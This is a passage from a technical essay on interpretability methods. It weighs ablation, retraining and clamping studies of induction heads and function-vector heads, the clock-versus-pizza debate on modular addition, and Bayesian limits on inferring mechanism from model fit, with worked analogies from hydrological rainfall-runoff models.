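| All that perform induction, including those that do both | 48 | 32 |
| All that carry function vectors, including those that do both | 40 | 40 |

The first two rows come from ablation with exclusion, which counts the 30 points from heads that do both toward neither mechanism. In those rows, function vectors look five times as important as induction. If the shared heads help by matching and copying, induction contributes 32 points and function vectors 10. If they help by representing the task, induction contributes 2 and function vectors 40. All four ablations would give the same results in either case, so telling the two cases apart requires changing what a head does instead of removing it.

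In real models, the effects may not add up. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five clearest induction heads eliminated between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the benefit that the models got from repeated text, depending on the model. These heads belonged to a larger group in which induction heads were concentrated. In four models, the harm from removing the five heads and the harm from removing the rest of the group added up to well over the harm from removing the whole group, so the benefit in those models can't be correctly divided into separate shares.

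Heads with opposite effects can also appear to do nothing when they are ablated together. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models that had to infer a rule from four labelled examples. Some heads supported the right label and others suppressed it. In one case, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability margin for the right label by 0.25 nats, removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. The small effect of induction heads after exclusion could result from similar cancellation, so the sign of each head's effect is worth measuring before ablating a group.

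### When induction works on more than tokens

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head showed the reverse change. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, so the conclusion about the fully trained models may not hold for early training.

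Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism, but this does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. They also consider that function-vector heads might combine induction with something else, but this fits poorly with the damage from removing function-vector heads with low induction scores. Training models to form more or fewer induction heads, as in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), tests such ideas more directly.

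Later work suggests that some function-vector heads perform a more abstract kind of induction. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-70B sequences of random tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. The examples in a prompt had no tokens in common, so the model had to continue the pattern and could not repeat an earlier continuation. Most of the heads that predicted whether A or B should come next, which they call symbolic induction heads, were not ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, the symbolic induction score correlated at only 0.13 with the standard induction score but at 0.82 with the function-vector score. The 0.82 correlation may be inflated, because both scores measured causal effects on the same two patterns, while the standard induction score came from attention to random text.

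*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) avoided this imbalance by selecting both groups of heads by causal effect. One group copies single tokens, and the other copies words or names that span several tokens. In Llama-2-7B, removing the token-copying heads ruined the copying of nonsense but spared translation. Removing the word-copying heads harmed performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms but spared literal copying. The results for removing token-copying heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B. A test on random tokens is designed to find token-copying heads, so the conclusion against induction heads applies mainly to literal copying.

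The two mechanisms may also be successive steps of one process. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts in which sentences of one class were labeled "foo" and sentences of another "bar". In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, they found heads that match the new sentence with earlier sentences of the same class and copy their label. They describe these as induction heads that match on a class instead of a token. In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads that the standard induction score selected behaved differently, and removing them raised the margin for the right label by about one nat.

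In Qwen3-4B, two earlier heads supply the class of the new sentence. Gao and Gao consider the output of these heads the same kind of object as a function vector, although it represents the sentence's class and not the whole task. When they replaced this output with its value for a sentence of the other class, the margin fell by 0.53 nats. When they also kept later heads from using the new value to decide where to attend, the margin fell by only 0.14 nats. The matching heads therefore depend on the earlier signal. Comparing the damage from removing each group would not show which "drives" the answer, because the process needs both.

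## Changing one part of the architecture or training and retraining

When a head both performs induction and carries a function vector, ablating it can't show which role matters for in-context learning. A researcher can instead train a second network under conditions that make induction easier or harder to learn, and check whether in-context learning changes too. Retraining resembles swapping one equation in FUSE and recalibrating, because all the weights can adjust to the change. A retrained network may produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism, so a hypothesis about mechanism should predict which parts will produce the behaviour as well as how the behaviour will change.

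### Making induction possible in one layer

Olsson and colleagues made a very small change of this kind. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position. Normally a key contains information about the preceding token only if a head in an earlier layer has supplied it. The "smeared key" architecture mixes the two keys directly:

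new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. In the text AB…A, a head with s near 0 has A's key at B's position. The second A's query matches that key, so the head can attend to B and promote it as the next token without help from another layer.

If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the sudden improvement that normally occurs only in deeper models, and deeper models might improve earlier than usual. If induction is only one of several major sources, part of the improvement in deeper models should still come at the usual time. In the experiment, one-layer models learned from context, and deeper models began learning from context earlier than usual.

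The change adds one number per head, so extra capacity probably doesn't explain the result. But smeared keys give a head information about the preceding token that it can also use for purposes other than induction, such as recognising words that span two tokens. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction is the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and they warn against strong inferences about large models.

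### What has to match

Two training runs can differ in many ways besides the part under test, and each difference can produce a false result:

| What to match | How a mismatch can mislead |
|---|---|
| Data and their order | One network develops a mechanism sooner because it met suitable examples sooner |
| Compute | The network with less training lacks a mechanism that it was about to develop |
| Parameter count | An added part helps only because it makes the network bigger |
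| Tuning effort | The favoured design wins because someone tried twenty learning rates for it and one for its rival |
| Seeds | Two runs of the same design differ as much as the two designs do |

Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so seed variation alone could easily produce a gap of 3 points. With five seeds per design, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 1.3 points.

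Researchers often cannot match everything between two designs. Removing a head also removes its parameters, and widening the other heads to compensate changes a second part of the architecture. Identical training settings may also suit one design better than the other, so a fairer comparison runs the same search over settings for both designs and compares the best results. Where a mismatch is unavoidable, an extra control can measure its effect.

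### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, left the architecture alone and changed which predictions count in training. Their method, HAPAX, ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. If "red car" occurs twice, the model still reads both occurrences, but its prediction of the second "car" doesn't count. The loss is

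L = −(1/|U|) Σ ln p(x_t | earlier tokens), summed over the positions t in U

where U is the set of positions that still count. The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which masked 31.7 percent of the tokens.

The HAPAX model therefore learned from fewer predictions, which alone might have weakened copying. To check, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with the same number of positions masked at random. After 5,000 steps, the normal model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7 percent of the time, the randomly masked model 93.5 percent, and the HAPAX model 13.3 percent. The choice of masked positions therefore caused the difference, at least up to step 5,000, when the control run ended.

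By the end of training (step 19,900), 12 of the normal model's 128 heads had scored above 80 percent at least once on the attention test for induction, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks that require new answers, such as naming a country's capital. In some tasks the right answer often appears in one of the prompt's examples anyway, so they also ran a version without such examples.

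| Average accuracy (%) | Normal | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, standard prompts | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| All 34 tasks, answer excluded from examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Three sentence-level tasks, standard prompts | 39.2 | 9.4 |
| Three sentence-level tasks, answer excluded | 4.7 | 18.1 |

The HAPAX model's result in the second row may come from avoiding repetition, so it does not show that the model is better at inferring tasks. At every position that counts toward its training loss, the right token is one that has not yet followed the current token in that context. The model can therefore lower its loss by avoiding repetition, and there are signs that it learned to. Of the ten heads that scored highest on the attention test, six suppressed the token they attended to, compared with two in the normal model. When the right answer is not in the prompt, every answer in the prompt is wrong, so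 a model that avoids repeating those answers has an advantage.

The result still counts against Yin and Steinhardt's suggestion that induction heads might be a stepping stone to function-vector heads. In the HAPAX model, function-vector heads developed and mattered for the tasks even though few induction heads had formed. With the answer excluded, the ability to do the tasks also appeared at about the same time as in the normal model. This ability therefore does not require a large, sudden growth of induction heads, although a little induction might be enough. A stricter version of HAPAX, which also masked pairs of similar tokens, cut copying accuracy by 89 percent relative to the normal model, compared with 66 percent for the basic version. With the answer excluded, the stricter version still beat the normal model on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly.

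The loss difference between tokens 50 and 500 improved sharply in the normal model but worsened during HAPAX training, even as the HAPAX model learned the tasks. This retraining result supports what ablations had suggested, that the measure mostly tracks copying. The smeared-key result relied on the same measure, so it is better evidence about copying than about learning new tasks from examples.

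The main comparison used one seed, and the starting weights seem to have influenced which heads attended like induction heads. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with a previous-token head from the partly trained normal model and inserted it into the untrained network. The highest induction score among the untrained network's later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three highest-scoring heads were also among the top five in the fully trained normal model. Two extra pairs of runs with other seeds showed similar trends, but they also used different hardware and numerical precision.

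### Giving a model practice at copying

If induction heads drive in-context learning, extra training on copying might improve it. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* tests this with Bi-Induct, which adds short artificial snippets to the training data. Each snippet consists of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in either the same or reverse order. At the start of training, a snippet precedes half of the natural texts, and this share falls steadily to zero. The experiment used models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, three seeds, and the same total number of training tokens with and without snippets.

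At the two smaller sizes, the snippets produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers. Few-shot performance hardly changed. On 14 standard benchmarks, the 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 23.6 percent without snippets and 23.9 percent with forward-copying snippets. Results were also similar on 19 simpler tasks, such as choosing an item from a list.

At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did clearly better on the simpler tasks. According to the study's summary, the snippets reliably increased induction activity, but the measurements at this size show the opposite. Among the selected heads, 12 had a positive induction score in the natural-text model, compared with 6 in the forward-copying model, and the natural-text model's scores peaked higher. Because theifntervention did not increase induction at this size, the result does not test whether more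 induction helps. Only the smaller models support the claim that induction can increase without improving performance.

To keep compute equal, the snippets replaced natural text, so models trained with snippets saw less of it. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest. The harm from losing natural text could have hidden a benefit from copying. Comparing forward with reversed snippets largely removes this problem, since both displace the same amount of text. Forward copying had no consistent advantage in that comparison either on the standard benchmarks.

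The study then ablated the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer. In the 1-billion-parameter models, this lowered scores on the simpler tasks by 19.5 percent after natural training and 14.5 percent after forward copying, while removing random heads lowered them by 4.0 and 2.6 percent. In the smallest models, the drops were 22.6 and 4.9 percent, but removing random heads raised scores by 17.0 and 7.3 percent, so the figures are noisy. The pattern suggests that training on copying made the models depend less on their top induction heads, perhaps because several heads had learned the same function.

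### Adding a part that copies

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, changed the architecture by giving language models a separate output for copying. It assigns a weight to each earlier position in the text, and adding up the weights of positions with the same token gives a probability for that token. The model mixes this with its ordinary prediction:

p(token) = (1 − λ) × p_ordinary(token) + λ × p_copy(token)

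The model recomputes λ at each position. Both designs used identical training settings, and at 1.7 billion parameters the copying output added about 0.5 percent to the parameter count and 3 percent to the compute. In models with 135 million parameters, the gains were 15 to 40 times the standard deviation between seeds, so random variation and the larger network are both unlikely to explain them.

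Godey and Artzi counted induction heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter models by feeding them a random sequence twice. At a total length of 128 tokens, the models with a copying output had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models, yet they copied better. This suggests that the added part took over work that attention heads would otherwise have learned. If so, we can infer little from the small number of induction heads in these models about how much ordinary models rely on theirs.

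However, the new part changes two things at once, adding both a way to copy and a new route for the training signal. The ordinary output layer expands a few hundred or thousand activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. During training, the signal passes back through the same layer, and in the 135-million-parameter models it lost over 99 percent of its size there. The copying output has one score per earlier position, so it preserves much more of the signal when the text so far is short.

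To separate the two effects, Godey and Artzi kept the copying output but blocked its training signal from reaching the rest of the network. Most of the benefit disappeared. They also trained models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary is small enough to avoid the bottleneck, and found no benefit from the copying output. Both results suggest that the new models improved mainly because more of the training signal got through. Counting induction heads in the models with the blocked signal would help show whether the drop in their number has the same cause.

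### The clock and the pizza

Researchers disagree about what a similar swap did to networks that perform modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, varied how far a small transformer could learn where to attend. They replaced its attention weights M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J gives every position the same weight. At α = 0 attention is constant, and at α = 1 it is fully learned. The task was addition modulo 59.

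The clock account, which adds angles, and the pizza account, which averages points on a circle, imply different logits for a candidate answer c:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, both 3 + 5 and 1 + 7 equal 8. The clock formula gives the right answer a logit of 1 in both cases. The pizza formula gives 0.87 for 3 + 5 but 0 for 1 + 7, because 1 and 7 lie opposite each other and their positions average to the centre of the circle. The positions of 2 and 8 also average to the centre, but 2 + 8 is 10, so this average doesn't distinguish an answer of 8 from an answer of 10. A pizza network needs several circles with different spacings to get every sum right.

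Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. *Gradient symmetricity* is close to 1 if small changes to the two inputs' representations affect the output in the same way, as the pizza account predicts. *Distance irrelevance* is close to 0 if the logit of the right answer depends mostly on a − b, also a sign of the pizza algorithm. A typical network with constant attention scored 0.99 and 0.17, and one with learned attention scored 0.33 and 0.85. As α increased, the trained networks switched from pizza to clock. The switch came at a higher α in wider networks, so the effect of changing attention depended on width.

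The plots of this switch include only the networks that arranged the numbers in circles, 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task. α may affect which networks are in this selected group, and the networks outside it may have used neither algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm. They examined the input to each neuron in the first MLP layer, which is approximately

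cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

with φ and ψ fixed for each neuron. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the neurons with the same w receive only two independent quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of the pizza average, apart from a factor of two. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the neurons receive four quantities, which describe a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

Across hundreds of trained networks, φ and ψ were usually close under both constant and learned attention. Two dimensions explained over 99 percent of the variation in a group of neurons, even in a clock model that Zhong and colleagues had released. The method could detect a different arrangement, because it found a torus in a network without attention that received the two numbers side by side. At a more abstract level, McCracken and colleagues found that the number of different frequencies k grew with the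 logarithm of the modulus in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention.

These findings make it hard to maintain that learned attention produces a pure clock, but they don't show that attention makes no difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the two older measures and found that neither always separates the two kinds of transformer. But on gradient symmetricity, the statistical distance between the two kinds was 0.78, compared with 1.35 between the two attention-free designs, which lie at opposite extremes. The researchers call the distance between the transformers small in the text but label it "very strong" in the results table.

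The two kinds of transformer also had different training settings. With learned attention, the learning rate was three times as high and the penalty on large weights was 25 times as high. These differences could have affected how similar the two kinds were, but they can't explain the pizza pattern in Zhong and colleagues' own clock model.

I think a test in the 2023 paper is the best evidence that a real difference remains. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of the number representations and removed the rest. The constant-attention network then failed completely at certain values of a − b, as the pizza account predicts, but the accuracy of the learned-attention network did not depend on a − b. At those values, the average of the two number representations lies at the centre of the circle and cannot identify the sum, so the learned-attention network must have had some other information about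 it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in networks with learned attention also respond to the sum, as in the clock account, and these neurons may be the source of that information.

The pizza pattern could therefore account for nearly all the variation in the neurons while a small remainder handles the pairs of numbers that the pizza algorithm gets wrong. Removing that remainder from a learned-attention network would test this. If the network essentially uses the pizza algorithm, it should still work about as well as before. But if the remainder handles those pairs, as in the clock account, the network should make errors when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle.

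### When other parts take over

A network may use a part that its task does not require. For example, in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on prompts with two labelled images of handwritten characters and a third image to label. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so the model had to find the matching character and copy its label.

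The second layer had eight heads, and Head 3 became the strongest induction head. When Singh and colleagues switched off the other seven after training, the network still got 98 percent of the answers right. They then retrained the network eight times from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active throughout, using a different head each time. Every network learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly than the full one.

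The task therefore does not require Head 3, but the original network used it. A likely reason is that training changes weights only while errors remain. In the full network, Head 3 learned fastest and removed most of the errors before the other heads became as good. When Head 3 was absent, the errors remained, and training kept improving whichever head was available. Removing Head 3 from the finished network lowered performance by only about one percentage point, because the other heads together could make up for its absence.

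Retraining shows what is possible. For example, the HAPAX model is evidence that a language model can learn to do new tasks from examples with few induction heads, even if ordinary models use induction heads for this.

Showing that a part is necessary takes more care, because a failed run may have been too short or badly tuned. If Singh and colleagues had stopped the single-head runs as soon as the full network learned the task, they might have concluded that one head was not enough. When every seed fails despite long training and equal tuning, the part is probably necessary under that architecture, data and training procedure. The case is stronger if there is also a reason why nothing else could replace the part. For example, one-layer transformers normally cannot combine two attention heads in sequence, and smeared keys removed exactly this obstacle.

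A finished network may no longer use a part that it needed during training. Early in Singh and colleagues' runs, the first-layer heads helped the network answer by writing directly to the output. By the end of training, blocking that direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

### Clamping a part to see what slows learning

Retraining can also show how a part affects the ease of learning. Singh and colleagues used *clamping* to study why induction appears suddenly after a long plateau. Clamping fixes one step of the computation in its finished form from the start of training while the rest learns normally.

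A simplified version of their mathematical model suggests an answer. Suppose that success requires three quantities whose product should be 1, so the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes a at a rate proportional to

(1 − abc) × bc

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, a initially learns at a rate of about 0.01, because b and c are too small for a change in a to help much. If b and c are clamped at 1, the rate is 0.9, about 90 times faster. With nothing clamped, all three grow slowly until they are large enough to speed one another up, so the loss plateaus and then drops suddenly.

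In the real network, clamping only the first-layer attention to the previous token changed the sudden drop little. Clamping everything the first layer contributes shortened the drop from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. Learning became smooth when the network only had to learn to copy labels, and nearly smooth when it only had to learn to match characters. Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden change comes from three interacting parts: passing on information about the previous token, matching characters, and copying labels.

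They then used clamping to explain why some datasets delay induction. More kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more possible labels slowed copying but not matching. Training the whole network would have shown a delay in both cases, but not which part caused it. These results measure how fast the network learns each part when the others already work perfectly, which never happens in normal training.

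## When a better fit supports a claim about mechanism

Suppose explanation A correctly predicts a network's output after 95 percent of swaps, and explanation B after 85 percent. A matches the network more closely, but this supports A's proposed mechanism only to the extent that A would have scored worse if that mechanism were wrong. The same holds for any measure of fit, including the error in a river's simulated flow, interchange accuracy, the faithfulness of a circuit, and the share of a network's accuracy that an explanation helps to prove.

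### How much a good score should change the odds

Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds on A after the score = odds on A before × P(score | A true) / P(score | A false)

This fraction, the likelihood ratio, is close to 1 if A would probably have reached the score whether or not A was true. In that case, even a perfect score is almost no evidence for A.

Searching for an alignment map pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. Suppose a true explanation always reaches the required score, and a false one has a 3 percent chance of reaching it with any single map. If researchers try n independent maps and keep the best, a false explanation passes with probability 1 − 0.97ⁿ.

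| Maps tried | Chance that a false explanation passes | Likelihood ratio | Probability of A, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 33 | 97% |
| 10 | 26% | 3.8 | 79% |
| 100 | 95% | 1.05 | 51% |

The score is the same in all three rows. Real maps resemble one another, so the chance of a false pass rises more slowly than the rows show. But Méloux and colleagues describe a common search method that adjusts the map by gradient descent and can spread one variable over many neurons, so it covers far more than a hundred possible maps.

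Flexibility also matters when A has a specific rival. Suppose an experiment has ten possible results. A predicts one of them, while B has an adjustable part that lets it produce any of the ten. If A's result occurs, both explanations fit perfectly once someone has tuned B. But B gave that result only a one in ten chance beforehand, so the likelihood ratio is 10 in A's favour. To get this answer in general, statisticians average a model's likelihood over all its parameter settings instead of using the best one. A common shortcut is the Bayesian information criterion,

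BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and L the likelihood at the best setting. Lower is better. With 2,000 days of data, each extra parameter has to raise ln L by about 3.8 to pay for itself.

Parameter counts can misrepresent a model's flexibility, however, because some parameters only have an effect at certain settings of the others. In *Beware of complexity bias*, Janssen and Yang (2026) generated artificial river flows with HBV, a widely used rainfall-runoff model, then added noise and fitted HBV to the noisy flows. They did this 8,020 times for each of three kinds of noise. In 89 to 92 percent of the runs, the fitted parameters matched the data used for fitting better than the true parameters did, but matched other data less well.

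After calibration, most of HBV's optional parts were active more often than they should have been. For example, one equation for fast flow operates only when the water in an upper store exceeds a threshold. Calibration tended to set this threshold too low, which made the equation active on more days and provided another parameter to fit to the noise. The bias was small in the Pacific Northwest, where the ground is often wet enough for fast flow anyway. A hydrologist who trusted the best fit would therefore have overestimated how often fast flow occurs, even though every equation in the model was correct. Penalising the use of optional parts brought the parameters closer to their true values but lowered the share of overfitted runs by at most 1.3 percentage points.

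### From whole models to single mechanisms

A likelihood belongs to a complete model, but the claim under dispute usually concerns one part of it. In 2021, hydrologists using FUSE proposed a way to get from one to the other. They call each optional equation or type of store a mechanism, and compute its probability by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the model structures that contain it. (A posterior probability is the probability after taking the data into account.)

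With two options for percolation and two for surface runoff, there are four structures. Suppose their posterior probabilities are as follows:

| | Runoff option R1 | Runoff option R2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percolation option P1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Percolation option P2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The best structure, P1 with R1, has a probability of only 0.40, so it is more likely wrong than right. But P1 itself has a probability of 0.70, because the second-best structure also contains it. The best structure can also contain the less probable option. If the two structures with P1 had probabilities of 0.40 and 0.05, and the two with P2 had 0.30 and 0.25, the best structure would still be P1 with R1, but P2 would be more probable than P1, by 0.55 to 0.45.

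The sum favours options that appear in many structures. Suppose six of nine structures contain P1, three contain P2, and the data don't favour any structure, so each has a probability of 1/9. P1 then gets 0.67 just because more of the software's structures contain it. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each sum by the number of structures in it and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.5 for each option here.

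They accepted an option as "dominant" only if its probability exceeded 0.75, which makes it more than three times as probable as all its alternatives together. The probability also had to stay above 0.75 in nearly all of 10,000 random resamples of the structures. By this rule, the table above would not establish a dominant option for either process.

The test covered seven processes with two to four options each, which gave 624 structures. The researchers first chose one structure as the truth, simulated a river with it, and added noise at three levels, with 50 repetitions per level. The method gave a conclusive result in 92 percent of cases at low noise, 84 percent at medium noise and 80 percent at high noise. None of these roughly 900 results was wrong. Percolation was the hardest process to identify, with conclusive results in 66, 22 and 10 percent of trials as noise increased. Its three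 options are all power functions of the water in a store, and fitting can make such equations almost identical, as the earlier example of two percolation equations showed.

On six years of real data from the Leizarán, a catchment in northern Spain, the method identified an option for four of the seven processes: storage in the upper soil, storage in the lower soil, evapotranspiration and the delay before runoff reaches the outlet. On twelve years of data, it again identified an option for four processes, but with surface runoff in place of storage in the upper soil. The method never favoured different options for the same process in the two periods.

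The perfect record in the artificial trials depends on a true or nearly true model being among the candidates. The trials guaranteed this, and the noise had exactly the statistical form that the method assumed. On a real river, neither is certain. The probabilities add up to 1 even if every candidate is poor, so an option can reach 0.75 by being the least bad. Two wrong options can also compensate for each other and give a structure that beats one with two right options. Such interactions may have occurred in the artificial trials, because at the highest noise level the method identified interflow (sideways flow through the soil) more often than at lower noise, but surface runoff and upper soil storage less often.

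The same sum would work for a network if someone listed the options for each step of an algorithm and tested every combination. But the assumption would be harder to defend, because networks have no agreed list of processes like hydrology's.

### The same fit from different mechanisms

The choice of error measure can change which mechanism seems right. Khatami, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Catchment Models as Multiple Working Hypotheses*, studied this with a method called flux mapping. They ran a model with about a million parameter sets, kept the runs that came close to the best score, and recorded where each run's river water came from. The three possible sources were rain too intense for the soil to absorb, water from wet ground, and slow seepage. They plotted each run as a point in a triangle, placed according to the share of water from each source.

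In some of the Australian catchments that Khatami and colleagues examined, changing only the error measure moved the points to a different part of the triangle, while in others it made little difference. The measures give different results because they weight errors differently. On the short flow series used to compare them, a Nash-Sutcliffe score of about 0.8 could mean that the simulated flow was 75 percent too high on average, that its swings were 45 percent too large, or that its correlation with the observed flow was 0.9. Khatami and colleagues recommend a version of the Kling-Gupta efficiency, which treats the three kinds of error more evenly.

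The ambiguity remains even with a better measure. On Elizabeth Creek in Queensland, two streamflow models, SIMHYD and SACRAMENTO, both scored 0.92 on the recommended measure. SIMHYD's acceptable runs contained no significant runoff from intense rain, while SACRAMENTO attributed up to 40 percent of the flow to such runoff. The flow record cannot decide between the models because both fit it equally well, but field measurements of how fast the soil absorbs water could help.

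Two of the other catchments show how a difference in structure can distort such a comparison. SIMHYD has 7 parameters and SACRAMENTO has 15, yet on Kandanga Creek SIMHYD was the more flexible about mechanism. It could reproduce the flow with almost any mix of the three sources, while SACRAMENTO allowed a narrower range. On the Normanby River, random sampling of parameters gave best scores of 0.80 for SIMHYD and 0.69 for SACRAMENTO, but a guided search found 0.81 and 0.77. Most of the original gap arose because random sampling had more trouble with the larger model. Khatami and colleagues raise the same doubt about the rejection of the SWAT model after five million runs, because that model had 39 parameters to explore.

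### A wrong model rescued by a neural network

Hydrologists have also built hybrid models, in which a neural network adjusts the parameters of an ordinary rainfall-runoff model every day. The network is usually an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a series in order and stores information from earlier steps. They hope to combine the network's accuracy with equations that people can interpret.

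Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, tested whether a hybrid's accuracy depends on having sensible equations. They combined an LSTM with three models: a standard one, a single store that replaced nearly all the processes, and a deliberate absurdity. In the absurd model, rain enters the slow groundwater store first, then the faster store above it, and reaches the topsoil last. These are the median Nash-Sutcliffe scores for 669 British catchments:

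| Model | Fixed parameters | Parameters set daily by an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single store | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Absurd | 0.51 | 0.80 |

An LSTM that predicted the flow directly scored 0.87. With fixed parameters, the standard model beat the absurd one by 0.25, so fit was informative about structure. When an LSTM set the parameters, the lead shrank to 0.04, and the single store did slightly better than the standard model. The LSTM also pushed the absurd model's parameters to the edge of their allowed range, where the misplaced stores delayed the water as little as possible. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues advise against comparing structures in such hybrids by performance alone.

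They then compared the models' soil moisture, which the hybrids had not been trained to predict, with an independent reconstruction. The median correlation was 0.86 for the standard hybrid, 0.82 for the single store and 0.85 for the absurd model, so the standard hybrid's high correlation is weak evidence for its structure. Soil moisture mostly follows rain and evaporation, and all three models received data on both. An internal quantity is a useful test only if a model with the wrong mechanism would probably predict it poorly.

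A follow-up suggests a better one. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, measured how much the LSTM had to vary the parameters. They simulated rivers with a single store whose outflow was

Q = S^1.2 / 24

where S is the water in the store, and trained hybrids with right and wrong equations on the result. All of them fitted the flow almost perfectly. When the equation was right, the LSTM kept the parameters nearly constant and recovered the true values. When the equation was wrong, it varied them continually.

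One wrong equation was Q = S/k. It gives the true outflow only if k = 24/S^0.2, which is about 15 when S is 10 and 9.6 when S is 100. The LSTM did raise k at low flow and lower it at high flow, so the network was compensating for the exponent missing from the equation. A third hybrid contained the right equation plus an unnecessary threshold. The LSTM set the threshold to zero and again recovered the true values.

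Steady parameters do not prove that a structure is correct. On real catchments, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues found that an LSTM can also hold a parameter constant at a value where it has no effect, which removes part of the prescribed model. Researchers therefore have to check the parameters' values as well as how much they vary.

The opposite mistake is to reject a true constraint because it makes the fit worse. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* reports that forcing models to conserve water seems to reduce their overall skill, even though water is conserved in reality. Rainfall and streamflow records contain errors, and a model that is allowed to create or lose water can correct for them. This probably also explains why the standard hybrid scored below zero in 44 British catchments and the plain LSTM in only three.

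### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

An alignment map can make a false algorithm fit well, as the LSTM did for the absurd river model. The simplest maps assign whole neurons to each variable. More general ones transform the activations with an invertible function, swap some of the transformed coordinates, and transform back. Most researchers allow only linear functions, which rotate or stretch the space of activations.

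In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this limit, and under fairly mild assumptions, a map can align any algorithm with any network. In one experiment, their maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on the John and Mary task with untrained language models that had random weights.

The XOR network shows how this can happen. Suppose the network really runs the subtraction account ("at least one, but not both"), and someone wants to defend the two-case account with a free map:

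1. The map labels the activations for each input with the values that the two-case account requires. The activations for 10 get "first but not second" = 1 and "second but not first" = 0, and those for 00 get two zeros.
2. A swap from 10 into 00 changes the first label to 1.
3. The map converts the new labels back into activations. Since it is free to choose, it picks the activations for 10, and the network answers 1, as the account predicts.
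4. A swap from 10 into 01 makes both labels 1, which no real input does. The map can convert this into any activations that lead to the right answer.

The same method works for every other swap. The map computes the algorithm, and the network only turns the result into an output. The method requires only that different inputs produce different activations and that each possible answer results from some activation. Networks with random weights usually meet both conditions.

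Restricting maps to linear functions prevents most of this, but it assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly. A linear map can fail even though the algorithm is present in another form, and a more powerful map may succeed only because it implements the algorithm itself. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow.

Linear maps are a sensible default because each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations. It can therefore read a linearly encoded variable in one step, while a nonlinear encoding would take further computation, though some networks may well do that computation. Testing the map on new inputs also helps. A map that works like a lookup table would not be expected to work on inputs that were not used to fit it, so a complex map that generalises is better evidence than one that does not.

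### A swap that works through an unused route

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that swapping activations along a direction can change the output as predicted even when the network does not normally use that direction. They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x. Three neurons have the activations x, 0 and x, and the output is

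output = 2 × neuron 2 + neuron 3

Neuron 1 has no effect on the output, and neuron 2 is zero on every input, so the output on any input comes entirely from neuron 3. The table shows swaps from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1. A swap that transfers the input's value should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Swapped part | Activations after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
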